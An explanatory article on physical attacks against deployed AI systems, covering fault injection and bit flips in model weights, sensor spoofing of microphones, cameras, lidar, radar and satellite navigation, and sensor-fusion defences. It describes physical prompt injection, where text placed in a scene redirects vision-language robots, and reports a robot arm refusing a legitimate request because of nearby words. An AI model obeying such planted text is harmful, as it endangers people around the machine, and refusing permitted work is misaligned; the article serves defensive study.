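# Physical attacks on deployed AI systems, and what tamper-resistant hardware and runtime monitoring can do about them

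## What is a physical attack on a deployed AI system?

A physical attack on an AI system works through a physical effect on the system's surroundings, its sensors or the hardware it runs on. Examples include sticking a printed pattern on a road sign so that a car misreads the sign, and disturbing a chip's supply voltage while it computes. Stealing a password or typing a deceptive instruction into a chatbot is not a physical attack. Rowhammer is a borderline case, in which a program activates rows of memory cells so often that bits flip in the rows next to them. The attacker only runs software, but the attack works by disturbing the memory chip electrically, so researchers usually treat it as a form of fault injection, which means deliberately causing hardware to compute or store a wrong value.

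An AI system is deployed once it is doing its job outside its developer's laboratory, for example in a car, a drone or a security camera, or on a server that several customers rent. The developer tested it on working hardware, with sensors that nobody was interfering with. In the field, an attacker may be able to make the hardware malfunction or interfere with the sensors without touching the software.

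### From light to brakes

Take a car that has to brake because the vehicle ahead has stopped. Tesla's driving computer of 2019 is a convenient example, because its designers, Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues, presented it in some detail at Hot Chips, a yearly conference for chip engineers. (The second generation of the chip has three neural-network accelerators instead of two, but SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, describes the same layout inside each.)

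A camera's sensor turns light from the stopped vehicle into numbers. A dedicated part of the chip, the image signal processor, then cleans up the picture. WikiChip, an online encyclopedia of chips, lists noise reduction and tone mapping, which brings out detail in very bright and very dark areas, among its functions. An attacker can interfere before this processing in two ways. One is to change the scene itself with a patch or an object. The other is sensor spoofing, which means sending the sensor a crafted physical signal, such as a laser pulse, so that it outputs false data. The false data has the same format as true data, and the rest of the system processes it as usual unless a check catches it.

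The picture next goes through a neural network. The network consists of layers, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the stored numbers that it learned in training. The intermediate numbers that it computes for one particular image are its activations. A typical step multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products:

$$a = f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

Here $f$ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. The result $a$, called an activation, becomes an input to the next layer. Multiplications and additions of this kind make up 99.7% of all operations in the example network on Bannon and colleagues' slides.

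The Tesla chip does this arithmetic in its accelerators. According to WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla's Neural Processor In The FSD Chip*, each accelerator has its own 32 MiB of fast memory and reads up to 256 bytes of image data or activations and 128 bytes of weights from it per clock cycle. These go to a grid of 96 by 96 small circuits. Each circuit multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total, two billion times a second.

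At this stage an attacker can corrupt the arithmetic, for example with a glitch, a very short disturbance of the chip's supply voltage or clock. The attacker can also flip bits in memory, and how long the error lasts depends on whether those bits hold activations or weights. The network computes new activations for every image, so a wrong activation is usually gone by the next frame, but a wrong weight affects every image until something reloads the model from storage. Reloading doesn't help if the attacker has altered the stored copy.

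The network's output, say a vehicle 30 metres ahead, reaches the planning software, which decides that the car should brake. Control software then sends the command to the electronic unit that works the brakes. An attacker can interfere with this last step too. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and autonomous vehicles, describes devices that sit on the line to a motor and modify commands on the way. The machine then does the wrong thing even though the network's output was correct. Any computer-controlled machine has this weakness, with or without AI.

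An error early in the path may never reach the brakes. Feng and colleagues describe a simple version of a successful attack, in which a laser pulse hits the sensor, the perception software reports a ghost object, and the car makes an emergency stop. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, traced this attack through each software stage and concluded that it is hard to carry out. The ghost has to appear close to the car to trigger hard braking, and creating fake objects within five metres is difficult against modern laser scanners. They judged a moving ghost at medium range more feasible. Tracking software follows it over several frames, prediction software extends its course into the car's path, and the car brakes to avoid the predicted collision. They analysed published attacks qualitatively and did not run a road test. Their analysis also assumes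 separate modules for tracking, prediction and planning, so it doesn't cover cars in which a single network turns camera images directly into driving decisions.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

The harm from a flipped bit depends on how the computer writes the number down. Developers usually train networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign $s$, eight bits hold an exponent $e$ and the other 23 a fraction $m$. The value is

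$$(-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times 1.m$$

Take a weight of 0.75, which is $1.5 \times 2^{-1}$, so that $e = 126$. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.75. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by less than a ten-millionth. But flipping the highest exponent bit adds 128 to $e$, and the weight becomes about $2.6 \times 10^{38}$, which drowns out everything else in the sum. (*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) explains the same three cases with the number 1.5 and gives a huge value for the last one. Under the format's rules that flip actually turns 1.5 into the code for "not a number", which then spoils every sum it enters.)

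Devices in the field more often use 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the space and need simpler circuits. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) calls this the prevalent format for AI on such devices, and Tesla converts its models to it before sending them to customers. The conversion, called quantization, divides each weight by a scale factor and rounds the result to a whole number between −128 and 127. If the largest weight in a group is 0.5, one step is 0.5/127, or about 0.004, and the stored integer 20 represents a weight of about 0.08. Flipping its top bit changes 20 to −108, a weight of about −0.43. This is a big error, but a single flip can't change a weight by more than 128 steps.

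Breier and colleagues compared floating-point and 8-bit versions of four common image classifiers on a memory chip in the laboratory. After a single electromagnetic pulse, the floating-point versions lost almost all their accuracy, but the 8-bit version of VGG-11, a fairly large network, still classified around 70% of images correctly. So the 8-bit format itself gives some protection, at least against a pulse that doesn't target particular bits.

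### Entry points, access and goals

Judging a defence requires a threat model, a description of what the attacker can reach, knows and wants. Surveys classify attacks differently. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", 2026) sorts 20 attacks on vehicle perception by target module, medium and objective. Rahaman, Paria and colleagues, in *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, start from the chip and distinguish fault injection, side-channel leakage and hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits added during design or manufacture. The table below orders attacks along the path from scene to stored model and omits Trojans because attackers insert them before deployment.

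| Entry point | What the attacker does | Access needed | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Places a printed patch or an object, or projects light, where the sensors pick it up | From a distance or close by | Wrong output |
| Sensor | Sends a false or overpowering signal, such as laser light, sound or radio waves | From a distance or close by | Wrong output, no output |
| Computation, by disturbance | Disturbs the chip's voltage or clock, or aims an electromagnetic or laser pulse at it | In possession | Wrong output, no output, stolen model |
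| Computation, by listening | Measures timing, power use or electromagnetic emission (a side channel) | Close by or in possession; for some methods, only the right to run code on shared hardware | Stolen model |
| Memory | Flips bits in weights or activations | The right to run code on shared hardware (Rowhammer), or possession | Wrong output, no output |
| Stored model | Copies or alters the weights in storage or on their way to the accelerator | In possession | Stolen model, wrong output |

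Attacks by someone who has the device vary widely in the effort they require. As Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, laser fault injection needs an opened chip package and specialized laboratory instruments, while voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses leave the package closed and cost much less. The paper lists 17 earlier fault-injection studies on neural networks, of which 15 aimed to cause wrong classifications and two to extract the model. The targets were mostly microcontrollers and reprogrammable chips, though one was a finished commercial product, Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2. These researchers' experiments show what is possible with the device on a bench, but not that anyone has done it to a car on the road.

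*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites a model theft attack in which someone with physical access to a graphics processor (GPU) extracts a complete neural network from the unencrypted traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer. A tenant on a rented server has no such access. Rowhammer matters in that setting because it requires only permission to run a program.

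### Why the field is different

Running a model on the device itself helps protect the user's privacy, since their data need not travel to a cloud server. But Hommes and colleagues note that it also lets anyone who gets hold of the device inspect and disturb the model. Cameras and drones are unattended much of the time, and *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes smart cameras, drones, autonomous vehicles and networked sensors as often physically accessible. Many such devices have little tamper resistance because every protective part adds cost.

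An attacker can also buy one. The last of the Tesla slides has the line "You can own one today", and TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart to analyze them, has published a teardown of the later version of the computer. Where a manufacturer ships the same hardware and weights to a whole fleet, an attacker can spend months studying a purchased unit on a bench, with full physical access, and then use what they learn to attack someone else's car from the roadside. A threat model should therefore assume that the attacker knows the product well, even if they can reach the victim's system only from a distance.

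A second computer can check or replace the first, but field devices have little room for spare hardware. According to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, Tesla's computer had to stay under 100 watts and fit into existing cars, where cooling was limited. Tesla still included two chips and two power supplies, which its engineers said lower part costs made affordable. A battery-powered sensor with a few kilobytes of memory has no room for such duplicates. Breier and colleagues add that preparing a model for such a small device removes much of the redundancy among its weights that might otherwise have absorbed some of the faults.

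### Accidents and attacks

Hardware also goes wrong without an attacker, because parts wear out and radiation flips bits. In November 2025, Airbus asked operators to protect many A320-family aircraft after it analysed an in-service incident and found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls (Airbus, 2025). A working paper for ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes the mechanism as a single event upset, a bit error caused by a particle strike. The flight computer was not an AI system, but a neural network is stored in the same kind of memory cells.

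*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) shows what such an error can look like in a network. Researchers put an image-classifying accelerator in a proton beam. In one run, the first 61 answers were right, but the next 39 were all "bird", although the test set contained no birds. The answers kept arriving at their normal pace, the system log stayed empty and the supply voltages were in range.

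Feng and colleagues argue that deliberate and accidental faults can end in the same unsafe state, and that a hostile laser pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same perception error. One mechanism can therefore sometimes catch both. But an attacker can choose where to cause a fault. *SANAI* (2026), which models memory errors as random flips whatever their cause, scores the weights of a small image classifier by the damage that an attack on them would do, and finds the damage concentrated in the top 1%. Within a weight, the top bit matters most. In an 8-bit model, a random flip would hit the top bit of one of those weights about once in 800 tries, whereas an attacker who knows the model would target those bits first. Osborne (2026) recounts in *AI's hidden attack surface* how University of Toronto researchers reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping one bit in GPU memory.

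Protections against accidental errors rest on assumptions that an attacker can break. Error-correcting code (ECC) adds extra bits to memory so that the hardware can correct or detect a limited number of flips. This works well when flips are rare and scattered. Accidental errors occasionally get past ECC, and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) treats them as a problem for training large models, though it describes radiation-induced cases on the ground as comparatively rare. Attacks can produce several flips within one protected block of memory, which *BARE-AI* (2026) lists among the patterns that can evade simple codes.

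Duplicate hardware has a similar limit. VentureBeat's *Tesla claims its latest self driving chip is six times more powerful* quotes Elon Musk as saying of Tesla's two-chip computer, "Any part of this could fail, and the car will keep driving." This reasoning is sound for accidents. If each of two chips fails independently in one hour out of 10,000, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million. But that calculation doesn't apply to a spoofed camera image. According to AnandTech's notes, all the camera data goes to both chips, so both receive the same false picture, and if they run the same network they will agree on the wrong answer.

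## How can an attacker make a machine perceive what is not there?

An attacker can make a car react to something that isn't there by changing the scene or spoofing a sensor. Doctoring a road sign attacks the software that interprets images, because the camera records the sign correctly but the software misreads it. Sensor spoofing exploits the physics of the sensor, so it also works against machines without AI.

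### Changing the scene

A neural network can misclassify a picture after changes so small that a person would hardly notice them. An attacker can make such changes pixel by pixel in a digital image, but they rarely work on a real sign, because a faint pattern gets lost as the camera's distance, angle and lighting vary. Attackers therefore use bolder patterns and a technique called Expectation over Transformation. Their software simulates many views of the sign (near, far, tilted, bright, dark) and searches for the pattern that fools the network most often across them. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a pattern a camera can reliably pick up is usually visible to people too.

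Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed glasses frames, hats, stickers and make-up, and driving software with altered signs and patterned cars. They have also projected patterns as light, which an attacker can adjust on the spot, unlike a printed patch. Some of these attacks require full knowledge of the network, while others only require submitting pictures and reading the results. Wei and colleagues describe one attack on face recognition that cut the number of queries needed from thousands to dozens.

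Attacks that work against research models don't reliably work against products. In 2025, researchers at the security conference NDSS presented tests of published attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition. According to daily.dev, a news aggregator for programmers, some attacks succeeded every time against a specific function of a commercial system, but the results did not generalise. One reason is that commercial systems store the locations of signs they have recognised. An attack that hides a sign from such a system has to succeed at every sighting, while a fake sign may only have to fool it once.

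Robots that run on vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, can also be misled by written words, because the model may treat any text in the picture as instructions. *CHAI* (2025) describes signs optimised to redirect such models in three research systems, for drone landing, driving and object tracking, with success rates of up to 93%. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) applies the same idea to robot arms, using text notes placed in the workspace. The attacker needs no access to the robot's software or network.

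Ignoring all written text would be a poor defence. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports two laboratory trials with a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In one trial, a user asked the arm to box a toy rabbit, and the model ignored a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. In the other, it refused a legitimate request because an artwork nearby contained the words "stop look around". A robot that never read signs would avoid the second mistake but would make the first every time. Obeying only approved people, as a smart speaker might obey the members of a household, is not enough either. *CHAI* points out that this fails in public streets, where a car may have to follow the sign of a road worker it has never encountered. The robot has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in its situation, which is much harder than checking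 who wrote it.

### Signals that a sensor was not built to measure

A microphone is meant to respond to audible sound, but its membrane also moves slightly when a laser heats it, its wires pick up radio waves, and its amplifier distorts strong signals. In another *SoK*, about sensor hardware, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the risk from such unintended responses an out-of-band vulnerability. An attacker can use the kind of signal the sensor is designed to measure, but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound aimed at a microphone, or a different kind of signal, such as laser light.

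In a typical sensor, a transducer turns the physical quantity into a voltage, an amplifier boosts it, a filter suppresses unwanted frequencies, and a converter samples the voltage and outputs numbers. Each of these parts can help turn a meaningless disturbance into a plausible reading.

The main problem in the transducer is resonance. Many motion sensors measure movement with a microscopic mass on springs, which has a natural frequency. Sound at that frequency makes the mass vibrate strongly, even if the device is still. An attacker can also send radio waves into the wiring, because every conductor acts as an antenna. A conductor picks up radio waves best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long.

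The amplifier can then shift a signal to a different frequency. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input $x$ by a constant, but a real one adds a small squared term:

$$y = a_1 x + a_2 x^2$$

If $x$ consists of two tones with frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$, the squared term contains a new tone at the difference, $f_2 - f_1$. Two inaudible tones at 30,000 and 31,000 hertz thus produce a tone of 1,000 hertz inside the circuit, which is within the range of speech. An attacker can vary the strength of an ultrasonic signal in step with recorded speech, and the speech then reappears in the microphone's output. Very strong signals also reach the amplifier's voltage limit. If the amplifier cuts off the peaks of a vibration more than the troughs, the average shifts, which adds a steady false offset to the reading.

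The converter can cause a similar shift through aliasing. It samples the voltage $f_s$ times per second and has no information about what happens between samples. A vibration at a frequency $f$ above half the sampling rate therefore shows up at

$$f_a = |f - k f_s|$$

where $k$ is the whole number nearest to $f/f_s$. At 1,000 samples per second, a vibration of 1,010 hertz looks like a slow movement at 10 hertz, and one of exactly 1,000 hertz looks like a constant value. The filter should remove such frequencies before they reach the converter, but no filter blocks them completely.

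Manufacturers can't eliminate all of a sensor's unintended responses, because they come from the materials and circuits that make it work. Manufacturers also rarely look for them. As Xiao and colleagues explain, factory tests mostly check accuracy with the signals that the sensor is meant to measure, and tests for electromagnetic interference cover only certain frequencies. Still, many unintended responses are too weak to matter. Radio waves seldom disturb the inner structures of microscopic motion sensors, which are so small that only waves near the infrared would couple well. Nobody has yet used heat to inject a false reading, because heat is hard to send over a distance and changes a sensor's temperature slowly.

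### Microphones, motion sensors and cameras

The table gives the longest ranges that Xiao and colleagues found in published demonstrations. Most come from laboratories, and Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour the attack.

| Signal and target | Effect | Longest range shown | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound into a microphone | False speech, or noise | About 20 m | More range requires a bulkier device |
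| Laser light into a microphone | False speech | 25 m | The beam has to stay on the target, which usually takes a tripod |
| Sound into motion sensors and other non-acoustic sensors | False readings, or noise | 7.7 m | The attacker must know the resonant frequency |
| Laser light into an optical sensor | Blinding | Over 10 m | The beam has to stay on the sensor |
| Radio waves into a sensor's wiring | False readings, or noise | Usually short, often 10 cm or less | Expensive, bulky equipment and precise alignment |

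In 2017, DolphinAttack used ultrasound to give voice assistants commands that people nearby couldn't hear. Practically every microphone amplifier adds a small signal proportional to the square of its input, which recovers the spoken command from the ultrasound, so the attack works on many device models without special preparation. A few years later, Light Commands used a laser whose brightness varied like the sound wave of a spoken command. The light warms parts of the microphone and makes them move, and the microphone converts this movement into a voltage as if it were sound. A closed window stops most ultrasound but lets light through, so a device behind one may still be open to the laser attack.

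An attacker can use sound to make a motion sensor's tiny mass vibrate at a high frequency (resonance), and sampling then turns this vibration into a slow wobble or a constant value (aliasing). As a result, a gyroscope, which measures rotation, may show a stationary drone as steadily turning. The attacker must first find the right frequency, which differs between sensor models, but this is fairly easy for someone who can buy an identical device and test it at home.

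Sound can blur the picture from a camera with image stabilisation. Such a camera uses a motion sensor to detect shaking and moves the lens or shifts the image to compensate. If sound makes the sensor register shaking that isn't happening, the correction itself causes the blur. An attack called Poltergeist showed in 2021 that blur caused this way could make an object detector miss objects, mislabel them or detect ones that weren't there.

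Attackers can also target a camera's image sensor directly. A bright laser blinds the sensor by driving its pixels to their maximum value. The laser can be cheap and small enough to hold in one hand, but software can easily detect a blinded camera. Electromagnetic interference has subtler effects. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang and Jiang, 2025) shows that it can add rainbow-coloured artefacts to images and cause object detectors to make serious errors. The interference changes voltages before the sensor converts them into numbers, so a digital check that the data arrived intact still passes. Comparing pixels with expected values doesn't help much either, because the correct values constantly change with the scene's light, texture and movement (*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, 2026).

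### Lidar

Lidar measures distance with laser light, and the attacker uses laser light too. No unintended response is necessary, which is why Xiao and colleagues leave lidar spoofing out of their framework. The sensor fires pulses in many directions and times the echoes. If an echo returns after a time $t$ and $c$ is the speed of light, the distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

A lidar records an echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds after its laser pulse as a point 15 metres away. Thousands of these points form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. If an attacker's pulse arrives at the 100-nanosecond mark and is stronger than the true echo, the lidar records a point at 15 metres, whatever is there.

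*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes the early attacks. Petit and colleagues created false points by recording a lidar's pulses and sending them back, but only farther away than the attacking device. Shin and colleagues then placed points closer to the victim, which requires predicting exactly when the lidar will fire next. Many newer models vary that timing at random. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which sends pulses in pairs with a changing gap and rejects echoes without the right gap. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from disturbing each other. They can't easily make the fingerprint much more complex, because extra pulses require more laser power, which is limited to protect people's eyes.

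Making a real object disappear takes less precision than creating a fake one. The attacker floods the lidar with strong pulses at a very high rate, which drown out the true echoes. The lidar then records random distances instead of the cluster of points that made up a pedestrian. A high pulse rate also helps the attacker get past fingerprinting, since some pulses will have the right gap by chance.

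Until recently, researchers had shown this only in laboratories or at walking pace, at distances of up to 15 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested it on a private test road in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian, who stood beside the lane for safety. A roadside device automatically tracked the car and began attacking from about 110 metres away.

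Under attack at 60 km/h, the object detector missed the pedestrian every time between 70 and 30 metres, and 96% of the time between 30 and 20 metres. Without the attack, it found the pedestrian every time between 40 and 10 metres. A car at this speed travels from 70 to 20 metres away in three seconds, and needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time.

The result for a lidar with fingerprinting is weaker. A refined version of the attack hid the pedestrian completely beyond 40 metres, but its success rate fell to 50% between 30 and 20 metres. The detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance even without an attack, so the 50% figure is not evidence that the attack still worked there. The team also projected a false wall in front of the moving car. This worked on an older lidar with predictable timing, but the random timing of newer models should prevent it.

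Sato and colleagues tested a vehicle under software control only at low speed. At 5 km/h it hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that the attack had faked. So nobody has yet shown a laser attack causing a crash at 60 km/h. The road was also straight and flat, the team knew the lidar's height, and the equipment was costly. The vehicle ran Autoware, an open-source driving package, and the researchers acknowledge that commercial robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own defences. The team notified companies before publishing.

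*SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports a real-world attack on a moving robot that used lidar to work out its own position. Position errors matter because a car is usually less than a metre from the lane markings, so even a small error can take it out of its lane. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes a way to manipulate lidar with electromagnetic interference instead of a laser. The interference gets into the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam, even in products that have passed strict interference tests.

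### Radar

Car radar has the same problem with radio waves. The common type sends a wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing wave has risen to a higher frequency, and the radar calculates the distance from the gap between the two. An attacker can change this gap by transmitting a copy of the wave with a slightly different delay. A difference of 10 nanoseconds shifts an object's apparent distance by 1.5 metres. Sato and colleagues cite a distance-spoofing attack that Miura and colleagues published in 2019, and an earlier demonstration of attacks on cars' radar and ultrasonic sensors. There is less public evidence for these attacks than for attacks on lidar, and neither experiment reproduced real traffic nearly as well as the lidar tests did.

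### Satellite navigation

Evidence that satellite navigation can be spoofed, or fooled with counterfeit signals, comes from ships and drones in the field as well as from experiments. Navigation satellites broadcast the exact time, and a receiver works out its position from the arrival times of several signals. A timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by 300 metres. Civilian signals usually have no encryption or authentication, so anyone with the right transmitter can imitate them. They are also very faint when they reach the ground, so a stronger counterfeit easily overpowers them. Jamming only drowns out the signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing is more dangerous because the receiver continues to work normally but reports the wrong position.

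Radio spoofing is also easier to do on a large scale than an attack on lidar, because a single transmitter affects every receiver in its area, while a laser has to follow one small sensor on a moving car. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a transmitter on land has a reach of 26 to 64 kilometres when ships' antennas are at typical heights.

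They looked for such areas in the positions that more than 367,000 vessels broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They predicted each ship's next position from its speed and course and flagged any report more than 5 kilometres from the prediction. They also flagged speeds above 60 knots and positions on land. A single odd track can come from a faulty transmitter or a crew hiding its voyage, as several tankers under sanctions appear to have done. They therefore counted only places where several ships showed such errors at the same time.

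Raymaker and colleagues found 31 zones, of which 22 show strong evidence of spoofing. Independent reports of spoofing exist for 13 of these. The true extent is probably greater, because the method misses shifts of less than 5 kilometres and attacks on single ships. Many of the ships may not have been the target. Off Gaza, dozens of vessels suddenly reported that they were at an airport in Jordan, a position no crew would believe, and the bursts coincided with escalations in the fighting. Raymaker and colleagues suspect that this spoofing was a side effect of air defence against drones, though they can't tell from ship data who was transmitting or why.

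Other false positions are easier to believe. In May 2025 the *MSC Antonia*, a 75,000-ton container ship, ran aground in the Red Sea and stayed there for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues, following earlier reports, attribute the accident to spoofing. Shortly before the ship ran aground, its reported position jumped onto a straight line that it wasn't following. In January, a bulk carrier and at least 11 other ships had reported false tracks in the same area. The latitude of those tracks matched the *MSC Antonia*'s reported latitude to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre. This suggests that a single source was active for months before the accident. The false position entered the ship's normal navigation equipment, and the study reports no AI system on any of the ships.

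The other recent cases involve drones. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones flew into Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot, damaging four empty tanks but injuring nobody. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them from targets in Russia (Höller, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026). In October, another Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania and damaged a moving car. Kyiv said more cautiously that Russian electronic warfare "may" have been the cause (Daily Baltic, *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania*, 2026). In September, a NATO jet shot down a Russian drone that Lithuania's president thought Ukrainian electronic warfare had most likely sent off course (The Moscow Times, *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine*, 2026).

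These are official statements by governments with a stake in the war, and they included no technical evidence. "Electronic warfare" also covers jamming, and a drone that has lost its signal can drift across a border without anyone steering it there. None of the three reports mentions AI in the drones' guidance. AI that relied on the same receiver would have started from the same false position, unless it could determine its location another way.

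## Can several sensors together expose a false reading?

Several sensors can expose a false reading if the attacker controls few enough of them and the error is large enough to stand out from ordinary noise. Sensor fusion, the combining of readings from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings, therefore makes many single-sensor attacks harder. It is much less effective against an attacker who fools two sensors in the same way or shifts one reading slowly.

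### From a false reading to a wrong action

Many false readings never change what a vehicle does. In their *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues traced the effects of a laser-made ghost car through a vehicle's software, and did the same for every other attack they reviewed. Each path runs from the attack, through errors in the software, to a physical event such as hard braking. Every step has a condition, and the error stops there if the condition isn't met.

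Tracking software tolerates occasional gaps between detections, so an attack that hides a pedestrian has to succeed in nearly every frame. Zhang, Luo and colleagues rate an attack as fully continuous only if it works in at least 90% of frames. Tracking can also help the attacker, because once enough false detections have started a track, the software continues to track the false object through frames in which the attack fails.

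Simple design choices in the prediction software can also stop an attack. In 2024, Lou and colleagues placed objects around a real parked car. The objects caused small lidar errors and made prediction software expect the car to move. Apollo, an open-source driving package from the Chinese company Baidu, would make no prediction for a stationary car. It also smooths the paths of moving objects before predicting, which removes some of the jitter that attacks introduce. Some other errors matter only in particular places, such as a misread stop sign, which is dangerous only at a busy junction and only if the car has no map showing the sign.

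An error that meets all the conditions can grow as later stages of the software process it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues demonstrated this by altering recordings of real traffic, without any attack equipment. In one test they switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second the tracker had discarded the car's history, and the new track was too short for a prediction, so the software had no forecast for a car in plain view. In another, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and a detector that combined camera and lidar missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In a third, an error of less than a metre in the self-driving car's own position made another vehicle seem about to accelerate towards it. These are selected examples, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often.

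### The case for fusion

If an attacker erases a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera still records the pedestrian. To hide the person completely, the attacker has to simultaneously fool a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. Researchers have mostly avoided this difficulty. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in Zhang, Luo and colleagues' review, only four targeted a system with sensor fusion. Most published success rates therefore come from systems that are easier to fool than a car with several kinds of sensor.

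How much combining sensors helps depends on what the car does when they disagree. If a car with a camera and a lidar brakes only when both report an obstacle, an attacker can hide a pedestrian by fooling either one. If it brakes when either reports an obstacle, fooling one sensor is enough to make the car brake for an obstacle that isn't there. Adding a third sensor, such as radar, and taking a majority vote prevents both attacks as long as the attacker controls only one sensor.

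Each sensor is good at something different, so real systems rarely take a simple vote. In late fusion, separate software for each sensor produces a list of objects, and the system merges objects from different lists if their outlines overlap enough. In early fusion, the software calculates where each lidar point would appear in the camera image, attaches the visual features found there to the point, and gives the combined data to a single network. Either method may rely mainly on one sensor for a particular quantity, such as distance.

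Hallyburton and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can fool a combined camera and lidar system by manipulating only the lidar. The attack works because a camera measures direction well but distance poorly. If an attacker places false lidar points in line with a real car but at a different distance, the points fall inside the car's outline in the camera image. The two sensors then appear to agree, and the system may adopt the false distance.

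Khan, Islam and Hasan's *SoK* covers 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. Only seven attack sensor fusion, and at least three of those manipulate a single sensor. Sixteen of the 48 propose fusion as a defence, but often without testing it against the attack they describe. Only 15 of the 48 include any real-world tests. Khan, Islam and Hasan explain these gaps by noting that synchronised attacks require expensive equipment and that academic researchers can rarely examine the fusion software of commercial cars.

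### Fooling the camera and the lidar together

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tested what happens when a car's camera and lidar both report the same non-existent object. In the attack they propose, one device projects an infrared pattern that the camera records as a pedestrian or a car, and another adds matching points to the lidar data. They simulated this without building either device, by editing 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. In each scene, they pasted an object into the image and added a matching cluster of points to the lidar data, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car.

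They then ran the scenes through an early-fusion system built around PointPillars, a widely used object detector. An attack counted as successful if the system reported the right kind of object in the intended place with a confidence above 0.5. Attacks succeeded in 342 of the 400 scenes, or 85.5%. The rate was 88% for phantom cars and 83% for phantom pedestrians, with average confidence scores of 0.75 and 0.56.

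The result supports only the conclusion that this system had no way to reject false data once the two sensors agreed. The phantoms were copies of objects from real recordings, so the detector did what its developers had trained it to do. It's also unclear how much the agreement mattered, because Khan and Hasan report no comparison with scenes in which they altered only the image or only the lidar data. PointPillars originally worked with lidar alone, so the false points might have been enough by themselves.

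On a road, the attacker would have to get both signals into the same fusion cycle and keep them aligned while the car moves. KITTI's lidar completes a scan every tenth of a second, and a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 metres in that time. The attacker would also have to estimate how the camera and lidar are positioned relative to each other. Khan, Islam and Hasan's *SoK* adds that car cameras have infrared filters, and that a laser strong enough to get through may overload the image sensor and lower the detector's confidence. The experiment used single scenes, so it didn't test whether the phantom would last long enough to make a car brake.

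### Robots controlled by a single network

Some newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and directly produces movements. Sensor fusion happens inside the network. These robots have no separate software for detection, tracking and planning, so there is no natural place for a check between those stages.

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four such models against six attacks on cameras and two on microphones. They first simulated the effects of each attack in Libero, a robot simulator with four sets of tasks. They then attacked a real robot arm with lasers, a projector, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound. The arm had a microphone, a camera facing the table and another camera on its gripper. It had to pick up a block and place it somewhere else. Each model had ten trials per attack.

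In the simulator, the OpenVLA model failed every task under strong laser blinding. The other three models, which combine images from several cameras, coped much better with most camera attacks. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra cameras, but they also suspect that two of the models, pi0 and pi0-fast, had memorised which movements went with which scene. Memorisation can let a robot finish a task despite a damaged image, but it would be of little use in an unfamiliar room.

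Much of the advantage disappeared on the real arm. The table gives the results for pi0, which was one of the most robust models in the simulator.

| Attack on pi0 | Tasks completed in the simulator (range over four task sets) | Trials completed on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85–99% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 24–78% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected image | 77–98% | 1 of 10 |
| Coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference | 81–99% | 6 of 10 |
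| Misaligned image from electromagnetic interference | 45–95% | 0 of 10 |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 40–96% | 3 of 10 |
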